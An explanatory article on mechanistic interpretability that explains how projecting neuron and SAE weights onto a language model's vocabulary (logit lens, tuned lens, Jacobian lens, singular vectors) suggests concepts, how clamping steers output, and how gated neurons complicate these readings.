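# Finding concept neurons by projecting their weights onto the vocabulary, and clamping them to steer a language model

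## How a neuron's weights affect the words a model predicts

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It contains tens of thousands to millions of small units called neurons. Each neuron consists of a few lists of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and don't change afterwards. Vocabulary projection is a way to guess what a neuron does from its weights alone. Multiplying the weights by the model's final matrix gives a ranking of every word in the vocabulary. If the top words are "dog, dogs, puppy", the neuron may be related to dogs. To test the guess, researchers hold the neuron at a fixed value while the model writes and check whether dogs appear in the text. Both techniques are part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.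 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field.

### From text to a score for every token

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that appears in much of this research, has 50,257 of them. For each token in the input the model looks up a vector, 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2, and this vector is the start of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. There is one such running vector for each token position. Every layer of the model computes something from it and adds the result back in. Since layers only ever add, the vector that comes out at the top is a plain sum:

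final vector = starting vector + everything the layers added

A sum can be taken apart again, and that is why it makes sense to ask what a single neuron contributed.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, for example from a noun to a pronoun ten words later. The feed-forward part, or MLP, contains the neurons and works on each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, about 37,000 in total.

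The model turns the final vector into a prediction in three steps. First, it normalises the vector, which roughly means rescaling it to a standard size. Second, it uses the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of each token's vector with the normalised vector, multiplying matching entries and adding the results, to get the token's logit, or raw score. A dot product is large when two vectors are long and point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions. Third, the softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, giving positive numbers that sum to one and can serve as probabilities.

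Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, the probabilities depend only on the differences between them, so adding 5 to every logit has no effect. If only the logit of "dog" rises by 5, its odds against any other token are multiplied by e⁵, about 148.

### What a neuron reads and what it writes

In its simplest form, a neuron has two weight vectors, a reading vector and an output vector. It takes the dot product of the reading vector with the stream and passes the result through a simple function, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its output vector by the activation and adds the product to the stream. Because the output vector is the same for every input, the input determines only how much of it is added.

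Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called the reading vector a key and the output vector a value, and older papers use the term "value vectors". The key responds to some pattern in the text so far. In the 16-layer model they studied, one key responded most strongly to text that broke off partway through a time range, such as "from 7:00 pm Friday until". On their account, the value favours tokens that could come next.

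Most current open models have a more complicated neuron. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried feed-forward layers with three weight matrices in place of two, so that each neuron reads the stream twice and multiplies the two readings:

activation = Swish(gate vector · x) × (input vector · x)

neuron's contribution = activation × output vector

Here x is the normalised stream at that position. Swish(z) is z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative. Suppose the gate vector's dot product with x is 2 and the input vector's is 1.7. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 1.76 × 1.7, or 3. If the gate vector's dot product is −5 instead, Swish returns about −0.03, and the activation is close to zero almost regardless of the input vector's dot product. The input vector's dot product can also be negative,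 in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it, and this greatly affects how to interpret a projection.

The version with Swish is called SwiGLU. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) notes that Meta's Llama models use it, while Google's Gemma models use the same design with a similar curve, GELU, in place of Swish. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the other models with SwiGLU. The three matrices have standard names, also used in *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024): the gate vectors make up the gate projection, the input vectors the up-projection, and the output vectors the down-projection. Shazeer found that models with gating predicted missing text slightly better for the same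 number of parameters, but offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Nobody designed gating to make neurons easier or harder to interpret.

### A fixed score times a varying activation

The step that makes vocabulary projection possible comes from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. Leave normalisation aside for a moment. Write u for the unembedding vector of some token, x for the stream before the neuron has acted, v for the neuron's output vector and a for its activation. Before the neuron acts, the token's logit is u · x. Afterwards it is

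u · (x + a v) = u · x + a (u · v)

so the neuron has changed the logit by a × (u · v).

The second factor, u · v, depends only on the model's weights, so you can compute it for every token without running any text. Sorting the vocabulary by this value gives the neuron's list of words. Applying the same multiplication to the residual stream partway through the model is known as the logit lens. The first factor, the activation, depends on the input but is the same for all tokens, so a larger positive activation scales up the scores without changing their order.

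A toy model with two dimensions and three tokens makes this concrete. Let the neuron's output vector be (2, 0) and its activation 3.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Fixed score (u · v) | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 2 | +6 |
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 | +4.8 |
| tax | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The odds of "dog" over "tax" grow by a factor of e⁶, about 400, while the odds of "dog" over "cat" grow by only e¹·², about 3.3. The neuron's output vector points exactly along "dog", but "cat" lies in nearly the same direction, so its score rises too. Real neurons also promote related words together. One output vector that Geva and colleagues looked at in GPT-2 had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers" among its top tokens. The top tokens suggest a topic because related words have similar unembedding vectors. This similarity also makes it hard to push a model towards one word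 without pushing it towards related words.

The 2022 paper's claim that a token's probability goes up whenever its score times the activation is positive is slightly too strong, because the probabilities must sum to one. If the three tokens in the toy model start at 33% each, the neuron raises "dog" to 77% and lowers "tax" to 0.2%, but "cat" also falls, to 23%, even though its logit rises by 4.8. This is mostly not a problem with a realistic vocabulary. If 50,000 tokens start with equal probability and all but "dog" and "cat" score zero, "cat" rises from 0.002% to 0.24%. The formula does give the exact change in the odds between two tokens.

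Barez and colleagues explain that, for any given input, normalisation amounts to a fixed linear adjustment, which the neighbouring weights can absorb, and a single rescaling factor. This factor scales the neuron's effect on all tokens equally, so it does not change their order in the list. However, the factor depends on the whole residual stream, including what the neuron itself has added. A very large activation lengthens the stream vector, and the rescaling then shrinks the contributions from the rest of the model.

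The formula's bigger gap is that it leaves out the layers between the neuron and the output. It covers everything a neuron in the last layer does. But a neuron in layer 5 of 30 writes into a stream that 25 more layers will read, and those layers can amplify its contribution, turn it into something else or cancel it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons mainly erase what earlier layers wrote. The formula still gives such a neuron's direct effect on the logits correctly, but that may be a small part of its total effect. Reading an early output vector as a list of words also assumes that early and late layers use the same directions to represent the same things, which the 2020 key-value paper itself called naive.

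### Neurons with more than one concept

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a unit of information that stays recognisable across different contexts, such as a dog, the colour red, or words of praise. By their description, a neuron for "blue" would have a large activation at the word "blue" and an activation near zero elsewhere, and changing the activation would move the model's output towards or away from blue things. A neuron that comes close to this is a concept neuron. Many neurons do not, including polysemantic neurons, which have large activations for two or more unrelated concepts and affect the model's behaviour on each of them.

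The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in small networks. In one experiment, a network had to store five features in two dimensions, where only two directions can be perpendicular. When the features occurred often, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was rare, it stored all five along overlapping directions. The overlap caused some interference, but this was tolerable because two features seldom appeared at once. When a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several features.

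This explanation is less certain for large language models than its popularity suggests. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. For example, a two-neuron layer can represent two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, although each feature could have had its own neuron. Some neurons may also appear polysemantic because they respond to spelling. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons that respond to "bank" in both the financial and the river sense, and found that most of them track the written word and ignore its meaning. A word list made up of tokens is clearly prone to the same confusion.

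Doubts about single neurons led many researchers to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained on many of a model's internal vectors to rebuild each one from a few directions in a large collection. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that the collection usually has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the model has dimensions. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. Vocabulary projection works on an SAE feature just as it does on a neuron, because both are directions in the same space.

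Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no extra training. They may also be better units of analysis than their reputation suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations of a model's behaviour in terms of feed-forward neurons can be as sparse as explanations in terms of SAE features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects, which is encouraging for the study of neurons but still far from one neuron per concept.

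### Clamping and further training

Clamping means holding a neuron's activation at a chosen value whatever the input. It is one form of steering, which means changing a model's internal values while it runs in order to change its output. The formula above predicts the direct effect of clamping. If the neuron would have had activation a and the experimenter fixes it at c, each token's logit changes by (c − a) × (u · v). In the toy model, holding the neuron at 3 when its activation would have been 0.5 adds 5 to the logit for "dog" and 4 to the logit for "cat". This increase applies at every token the model writes, even when the text is about an unrelated subject such as tax. Zhang and colleagues warn that changing the activation of a polysemantic unit can have unintended side effects, since the change affects every concept the unit helps represent.

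A language model's first training produces a base model, which only continues text and which most people never use. Further training on instructions and good responses turns it into an instruct model, which answers questions and follows requests. This training adjusts the same weights, so a neuron's "fixed" score can change whenever someone trains the model further. Changing the output vector or the unembedding vectors alters the neuron's list of words, while changing the gate or input vector leaves the list as it was but may make the neuron respond to different text.

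The arithmetic guarantees that a neuron with "dog" at the top of its list directly raises the logit of "dog" when its activation is positive. Whether vocabulary projection is useful depends on three further questions. The first is whether the list names the right concept, so that the neuron also responds to text about dogs and to little else. The second is whether clamping the neuron makes the model write about dogs in coherent sentences, after all the later layers have had their effect. The third is whether a neuron that meets both conditions in a base model is still associated with the same words after instruction tuning.

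## Methods that project activations and weights onto the vocabulary

Whether a neuron's word list identifies the right concept depends partly on how researchers produce the list. The oldest method, which also requires the least compute, is to multiply a vector by the unembedding matrix. Researchers first applied this method to the residual stream, found that it failed in some models and layers, and developed corrections. The classic studies of weights used the uncorrected version, so its failures on the residual stream help predict how it can fail on neurons.

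### The logit lens

The method comes from a blog post, nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020). The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide, and normally only the vector that leaves the last layer goes through the unembedding matrix. nostalgebraist put the vectors from earlier layers through the same matrix. With x for the residual stream after some layer and U for the unembedding matrix, this is

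logit lens(x) = softmax(U · norm(x))

Projecting a layer's activations onto the vocabulary takes one matrix multiplication and no training. On GPT-2, the results mostly made sense as predictions, though the very first layers sometimes gave nonsense. By the middle layers, the token that GPT-2 would finally rank first was usually already near the top. One test used the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "GPT-3, an aut", an earlier layer's top token was "oreceptor", and later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early layer's top token was "million", and GPT-2 finally predicted a comma, where the real text had "billion".

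nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2, but the logit lens would then return garbage. The post offers two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so leaving a direction alone is easy to learn. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Other models may not share these tendencies.

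GPT-Neo, a family of open models similar in design to GPT-3, was an early counterexample. nostalgebraist tested it in 2021 and got nothing useful from the plain logit lens. Keeping the model's last layer, and skipping only the layers between it and the one being read, helped somewhat. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tested this fix in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, giving GPT-Neo-2.7B part of the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer. Even with the last layer kept, the logit lens produced no readable predictions before layer 21.

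### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues start from the fact that the model's real output is

logits = U · norm(x + everything the later layers add)

The logit lens sets the second term to zero. If the later layers add roughly the same vector m to every input, omitting m shifts each token's score by about the same amount on every input, so the lens favours some tokens whatever the text. To measure this bias, the researchers compared the lens's average prediction over a large sample of text with the model's average final prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and a 12-billion-parameter one differ by 0.0068 bits.

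Coordinates also drift across layers. In the larger Pythia model, layer 4 introduces two dimensions with very high variance. Even without those two, the correlations between the remaining dimensions change steadily with depth, and in many models they change sharply at the final layer.

The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(x) = logit lens(A x + b)

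The vector b stands in for the missing average, and A translates the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Training adjusts A and b, but not the model, to bring the lens's predicted probability distribution as close as possible to the model's final one, as measured by KL divergence. Each lens trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens, or 66 million tokens in all. For a stream 1,600 wide, A has 2.6 million entries, whereas a separate unembedding matrix for each layer would need 80 million per layer.

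On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave sensible predictions at layers where the logit lens did not. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of extra error on general web text and no significant extra error on conversations. This suggests that fine-tuning leaves the layers' coordinates mostly intact, though the experiment didn't test whether individual neurons keep their meaning.

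The tuned lens has a weakness: it is trained to predict the model's final output, which may differ from what the vector at that layer represents.

### Projecting weights

A neuron's output vector v has the same number of entries as the residual stream, so the same matrix U applies to it. Geva and colleagues' list of words is the vocabulary sorted by the entries of U · v. Computing this product for all 37,000 neurons of the smallest GPT-2 takes about 1.4 trillion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in seconds.

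Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this to every weight matrix in the model. A reading vector needs an extra step, because the model never adds it to the stream. It only enters a dot product with x. Suppose a matrix U⁺ undoes the multiplication by U, so that U⁺U leaves every stream vector unchanged. Then for a reading vector k,

k · x = ((U⁺)ᵀ k) · (U x)

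On the right, U x is the list of token scores for the stream, and (U⁺)ᵀ k is a matching list for the reading vector. A high number for "dog" in the second list means that the neuron's reading goes up when the stream's score for "dog" is high.

In practice, Dar and colleagues replaced (U⁺)ᵀ k with U k. The exact version represents k correctly only if you keep all 50,257 numbers, but people usually read only the top few dozen. Those top entries represented the vector badly, and the top entries of the approximate version represented it better in GPT-2 medium. The word list of a reading vector is therefore a heuristic, chosen because its top entries are informative, whereas the word list of an output vector follows from arithmetic.

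Projecting attention weights onto the vocabulary produces tables of token pairs. One table shows how strongly one token attracts attention from another, and a second shows which tokens the model promotes after attending to a given token. For GPT-2's vocabulary, a full table has 2.5 billion entries, which is too many to read in full.

The evidence that these projections capture something real is mixed. After fine-tuning GPT-2 to classify film reviews, the researchers projected the changes in its weights and found words that express opinions about films. They also used the vocabulary to translate the weights of a film-review classifier into the coordinates of another model, trained separately and without that task. In 30% of cases, the result reached 70% accuracy with no further training. Guessing gives 50%, so this shows that some meaning carries over, but most attempts scored below 70%.

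The method also needs a linear final step, which GPT-2 has but BERT and T5 don't. Another limitation is that the derivation ignores normalisation.

Other researchers doubted that neurons were the right thing to project. In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*, Millidge and Black (2022), of the company Conjecture, reported that earlier examples of readable neurons looked cherry-picked and that most neurons gave no coherent list. They split up whole weight matrices instead. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix W as a sum,

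W = s₁ p₁ q₁ᵀ + s₂ p₂ q₂ᵀ + …

in which the p vectors are all perpendicular to one another, the q vectors likewise, and the numbers s, in decreasing order, give the strength of each term. For a feed-forward output matrix, one vector of each pair lies in the residual stream and blends the output vectors of many neurons. Projecting it onto the vocabulary works as before.

In the later layers of the GPT-2 models, Millidge and Black judged 70 to 80% of the 50 strongest singular vectors to be highly interpretable. Random matrices gave no meaningful word lists, so the result isn't just due to people's ability to find topics in any set of words. Both ends of a vector could be meaningful. For example, one vector from an attention head had words about fire at one end and ice at the other. Deleting a singular vector from the weights changed the logits of related words much more than those of unrelated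 words.

Still, a readable singular vector isn't necessarily a unit of the model's computation. The decomposition forces the vectors to be perpendicular, even though the model's concepts need not be. The model also applies its activation function to each neuron separately, so a singular vector has no single activation that an experimenter could clamp to switch it on.

SAE features are easier to handle in this respect because each has its own activation. The vector to project is the feature's decoder direction, which the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. Zhang and colleagues describe a feature whose top tokens include "Food" and "food".

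### Shared coordinates and the direct path

All these readings of weights assume that the neuron's layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer, and that the neuron's direct effect on the logits matters more than its effect through later layers.

The toy model from the previous section shows what happens when the coordinates differ. In that model, "dog" has the unembedding vector (1, 0) and "tax" has (0, 1). If an early neuron has the output vector (0, 2), "tax" ranks first in its list. But if a later layer swaps the two coordinates of the neuron's output, the neuron's final contribution is (2, 0), which makes the model more likely to output "dog".

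A neuron's direct path to the vocabulary can be misleading even when the coordinates match, because later layers also use what the neuron writes. For example, a neuron in the middle of the model might write the "dog" direction when the text is about a dog. Later layers could use this to make "barks" and "leash" more likely, with little change to "dog" itself. The neuron's top tokens would then match the topic but be a poor guide to the next word.

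Both assumptions are safest near the end of the model, where few layers remain to change the residual stream. Dar and colleagues cite earlier observations that the last layers often barely update it. Neither assumption has much support in the early layers.

### What distorts the ranking

Even where both assumptions hold, the order of the list can be misleading for technical reasons.

Many models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and the final vector into logits. With such tied embeddings, the "dog" direction in the residual stream can mean either that the current token is "dog" or that the next one should be. For BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-2, by contrast, nostalgebraist found that the early layers almost never looked like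 the input, though an unusual word such as "plasma" kept a fairly high rank. In models like BLOOM, an early neuron with "dog" at the top of its list may only represent the word the model has just read.

Normalisation can change a vector's direction as well as its length, which researchers often overlook. Dar and colleagues leave it out on the grounds that it changes only the length, but that is true only of the rescaling factor. GPT-2 also subtracts the vector's average and multiplies each entry by a learned weight, and both of these fixed linear steps can reorder the list of tokens. Suppose a neuron's output vector is (2, 1.5), which in the toy model scores 2 for "dog" and 1.5 for "tax". If the learned weights are 1 and 2, the scores the model uses are 2 and 3, and "tax" ranks first. A simple fix is to multiply the learned weights into the unembedding matrix before projecting.

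A neuron's token ranking also depends on the length of the unembedding vectors. A token with a long vector gets very high or very low scores from many neurons, so it appears near the top or bottom of their rankings even when it has no special relevance to them.

A vocabulary can contain tokens that almost never occur in the training text, called glitch tokens. One example in GPT-2's vocabulary is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit user name. Each training step lowers the score of every token that did not come next by moving its unembedding vector slightly away from the current final vector. Tokens that never come next get only these pushes, so their unembedding vectors all drift in roughly the same direction, away from the average final vector. A neuron whose output vector points partly in that direction raises all their scores together, and its list fills up with user names and scraps of code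 that share only their rarity.

Millidge and Black saw a broader version of this effect. The strongest singular vector of a matrix almost always had the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other. Neurons may well adjust the odds of common words relative to rare ones, so a list ordered by frequency isn't always an error, but it doesn't identify a concept. Subtracting the average unembedding vector doesn't change the ranking, because it shifts every token's score by the same amount. Researchers can drop rare tokens from the list or remove the frequency direction from the neuron's vector before projecting.

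### Patchscopes: using the model to describe a vector

A ranking of single tokens describes a vector only crudely. Patchscopes, a method by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, produces whole phrases by having a language model generate text from the vector. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, explain it with the word "UK". The experimenter runs the model on a text containing "UK" and copies the residual stream vector at that word from layer 4. The experimenter then runs a model on a second prompt that invites a description of a placeholder "x", and overwrites the placeholder's vector with the copied one. In this example the model continued the text by describing a country, which suggests that layer 4 already represents the UK as one.

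Patchscopes requires no training, and it doesn't assume that layer 4 uses the same coordinates as the output, because the remaining layers translate the vector. It needs at least one run of the model for every vector, which is slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Failures are also hard to diagnose, and Goswami and Bompilwar note that the fault might lie with the prompt, the source model or the model that generates the description. They suggest trying several models.

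Neurons are also harder to describe this way because a neuron's output vector is only a small part of the stream's state, whereas the copied vector in the "UK" example is a complete state. The experimenter has to decide how much to scale up the output vector and what to add it to, and those choices may affect the description.

### The Jacobian lens and other recent work

Plain projection is still widely used. In an April 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues list it as a standard tool for the residual stream, attention heads, neuron output vectors and SAE features. They class its evidence as correlational and recommend using such low-compute methods to generate hypotheses, which interventions should then test. Researchers have also returned to singular vectors. *Beyond Components* (NeurIPS 2025) uses them to find separate computations inside a single attention head or feed-forward layer, and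 *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) presents them as a training-free alternative to sparse autoencoders.

The most important new lens comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study by researchers at Anthropic. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures what the later layers do with a vector. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each entry of the final vector changes when someone slightly changes one entry of the stream at an earlier layer. The table differs from text to text, so the researchers averaged it over a thousand short passages, and over effects on the current position and all later ones. With J for the average at a given layer,

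J-lens(x) = softmax(U · norm(J x))

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. Computing J requires one backward pass through the model for each dimension of the stream, repeated for every passage. That's a lot of computation, but it's done only once per model, and the lens already outperformed competing methods when J was computed from ten passages. Once J is computed, each reading requires one extra matrix multiplication. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and released their code. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, offers the lens for open models such as Qwen.

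One of their prompts has the answer "red", and the model has to identify the planet Mars as an intermediate step. The three lenses gave quite different readings of the same computation. Depth here is the percentage of layers passed.

| Lens | What stands in for the later layers | Top tokens on the way to "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | nothing | fragments such as "vah" below 58% depth, then "Mars" and "red" |
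| Tuned lens | a map trained to predict the output | "red" from 38% depth onwards |
| J-lens | the average derivative | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

On all six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the J-lens found the step most reliably, and the tuned lens did worse than the plain logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues designed these tests to reward finding intermediate steps, which is what they built the J-lens to do. The tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the J-lens was worst. The J-lens is still more useful for studying neurons, because it measures what a change in the stream causes. The intervention results support this, since swaps along J-lens directions changed the model's answer substantially more often than swaps along the directions of the other two lenses. For example, on a prompt asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs,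 swapping the J-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

The same correction works for weights, with a token's score for a neuron becoming u · (J v) instead of u · v. In the toy model with the swapped coordinates, J v is (2, 0), and the list correctly starts with "dog". For effects at the neuron's own position, J is the identity plus the average contribution of the later layers, so the new score is the plain projection u · v plus a term for the neuron's average effect through those layers.

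How much the plain projection leaves out depends on depth. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens direction for a token is nearly perpendicular to its plain unembedding vector. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, rises to about 0.7 between roughly 38% and 58% depth and approaches 1 in the last few layers. A plain word list for a neuron in the last layers should therefore be close to the J-lens list, while a plain list for an early neuron may have little to do with the words the neuron ends up promoting. The J-lens doesn't solve this problem for early neurons, because its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. The researchers don't know whether the lens fails there or those layers contain nothing that corresponds to words.

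The direct-path assumption looks weakest for the neurons of most interest here. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next feed-forward layer and measured the size of the response. In the middle of the model, J-lens directions produced a response about ten times as large as random directions did, while the response to the output vectors of typical neurons was no larger than the response to random directions. A neuron that writes close to the direction of a word is therefore likely to cause an unusually strong response in later layers, and its direct effect may be a small part of the total. They also found that output vectors line up with word-like directions most often in the later part of the middle layers, so those layers are a sensible place to look for concept neurons.

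Unlike the plain formula, the J-lens relies on derivatives, which limits its use for clamping. Derivatives describe small changes, but holding a neuron at many times its usual activation is a large change, and the later layers may not respond in proportion. Averaging over passages also hides cases where a neuron promotes a word in one context and suppresses it in another.

Like the older lenses, the J-lens can only show concepts that have their own token. "Blackmail" appears as "black", its first piece. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they collected passages that break off just before it, averaged the stream vectors at the end of those passages, and adjusted the average to bring out what distinguishes that word from the others. This lens shows "blackmail" as one word. It takes a few hundred runs of the model per word, and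 like the tuned lens, it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer. A few irrelevant words kept appearing near the top, so the researchers deleted them from the vocabulary.

Some newer methods, similar to Patchscopes, train separate models to answer questions about a vector or to describe it in text from which another model can reconstruct it. These descriptions can express relationships that a list of tokens cannot, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that they take far more compute to produce and can include claims with no basis in the vector.

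Applying the J-lens to SAE features gives some idea of how many directions a word list can describe. One feature in Claude had "limits", "Limit" and the Spanish "lím" among its top tokens. It was active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "in the range of 0, 1", where the model wasn't about to write "limit", so the list reflected the feature's topic rather than the next word. Even at the best depth, only about 15% of features had such a sharply peaked list and did more than trigger a particular next token. Many of the others had clear functions but unrelated top tokens, including one that tracked the loop variable in code that counts down and another that tracked the first digit of a page range in a citation. A jumbled list is therefore poor evidence that a direction has no single meaning.

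## What a projection can and cannot show about a gated neuron

A neuron in most current open models has three weight vectors, so projecting it onto the vocabulary gives three word lists. The gate and input lists describe what the neuron detects, and the output list describes what it adds to or subtracts from the residual stream. The three lists can contain words for the same concept, related concepts or opposite ones. Gerstner and Schütze worked out how the three vectors interact, mostly from the weights.

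### How one neuron can promote and suppress the same word

The toy neuron from the first section has the output vector (2, 0), which puts "dog" at the top of its list. Its activation is Swish(gate reading) × input reading, where a reading is a vector's dot product with the stream. Whether the neuron raises or lowers the score of "dog" therefore depends on the signs of both readings.

| Gate reading | Input reading | Activation | Change in logit of "dog" |
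|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 3 | +6 |
| 2 | −1.7 | −3 | −6 |
| −1 | 1.7 | −0.46 | −0.9 |
| −1 | −1.7 | 0.46 | +0.9 |
| −5 | 1.7 | −0.06 | −0.1 |

Suppose the gate vector detects text about pets, and the input vector detects dogs as opposed to cats. In a text about a dog, both readings are positive, and the neuron multiplies the odds of "dog" over "tax" by about 400. In a text about a cat, the input reading is negative, so the neuron divides those odds by about 400. The output list is the same in both cases. An older ReLU neuron can't reverse its effect this way because its activation is never negative.

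The third and fourth rows are possible because Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.28. These negative values seem to matter for some neurons, although researchers have often ignored them and treated Swish as a smoother ReLU. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) describes neurons that use the negative region of their activation function to distinguish very similar inputs that differ in syntax. One of Gerstner and Schütze's examples, described below, also depends on this region.

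The neuron also has a symmetry:

(−input vector · x) × (−output vector) = (input vector · x) × output vector

Flipping the signs of a neuron's input and output vectors leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but reverses the output list, so "dog" moves from the top to the bottom. Training could have produced either version, so you can't interpret the sign of an output list without knowing the sign of the activation. The "California" neuron in the section on clamping is an example where the sign is reversed. Flipping the gate vector does change the model's behaviour, because Swish treats positive and negative inputs differently.

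Because of this symmetry, an older way of sorting neurons doesn't work for gated models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) defined prediction neurons as those with a few unusually high token scores, and suppression neurons as those with a few unusually low ones. This works in GPT-2, which has no gates, but in a gated model the output vector alone isn't enough to tell the two apart. Gerstner and Schütze guessed the usual sign of the activation from whether the gate and input vectors point in similar or opposite directions, but they call this guess not very trustworthy.

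### Enrichment, depletion and the other classes

Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons by comparing each neuron's output vector with its two reading vectors. They use cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite vectors, and count values above 0.5 or below −0.5 as a match. Because of the symmetry, the sign is meaningful only for the input–output cosine.

| Input–output cosine | Gate vector matches the output vector | Gate vector doesn't match it |
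|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| below −0.5 | depletion | conditional depletion |
| in between | proportional change | orthogonal output |

Their running example is a stream that already leans towards "review" as the next token. Enrichment and depletion neurons both detect this, but an enrichment neuron adds more of the "review" direction and a depletion neuron removes some. In the conditional versions, the gate vector detects something else, such as that a verb should come next. When it does, a conditional enrichment neuron strengthens any lean towards or away from "review", and a conditional depletion neuron weakens it. A proportional change neuron has "review" in its gate and output vectors, and the input reading determines how much of it the neuron adds or subtracts. An orthogonal output neuron writes a direction that matches neither of the directions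 it reads.

A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so "match" is a loose term. It's still far from chance, since two random vectors in OLMo-7B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. Few neurons have a cosine close to 1. Most enrichment-like neurons seem to add something related to what they detect, such as "Dublin" after detecting "Ireland", rather than the same thing.

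The survey covered 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. Computing the cosines took less than a minute per model. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons write a direction that they also detect, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reaches 50%. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. Neurons in the last layers tend towards depletion. In all 12 models, the median input–output cosine is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last layers.

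Output lists are the best guide to the logits in the last layers, but input lists are also most likely to include something that the neuron removes in those layers. This makes it risky to use the two lists interchangeably.

The 25% figure depends on the threshold. Gerstner and Schütze found no cluster of neurons with both cosines near zero, and many of the neurons that count as orthogonal output still lean towards enrichment or depletion. The pattern also varies between models. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons. In OLMo-1B, conditional depletion neurons peak at 17% of the neurons in layer 9 of 16.

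Results from older, ungated models don't carry over either. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained ungated models of up to 405 million parameters. In the largest, 83% of neurons had an output vector that pointed at least slightly against their input vector, up from half before training. They also warn that in gated models the weights alone may give the wrong sign, because the calculation also depends on the gate's value.

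It is uncertain why gated models strengthen concepts first and remove them later. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the middle layers collect related facts about a subject, and that the last layers remove whatever isn't needed to predict the next token. They had not yet tested this by disabling neurons.

### Double checking

In most of the surveyed neurons, the gate and input vectors are nearly perpendicular. Two such vectors can still seem to detect related things. In several of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the tokens in both lists were about the same concept, a pattern they call double checking.

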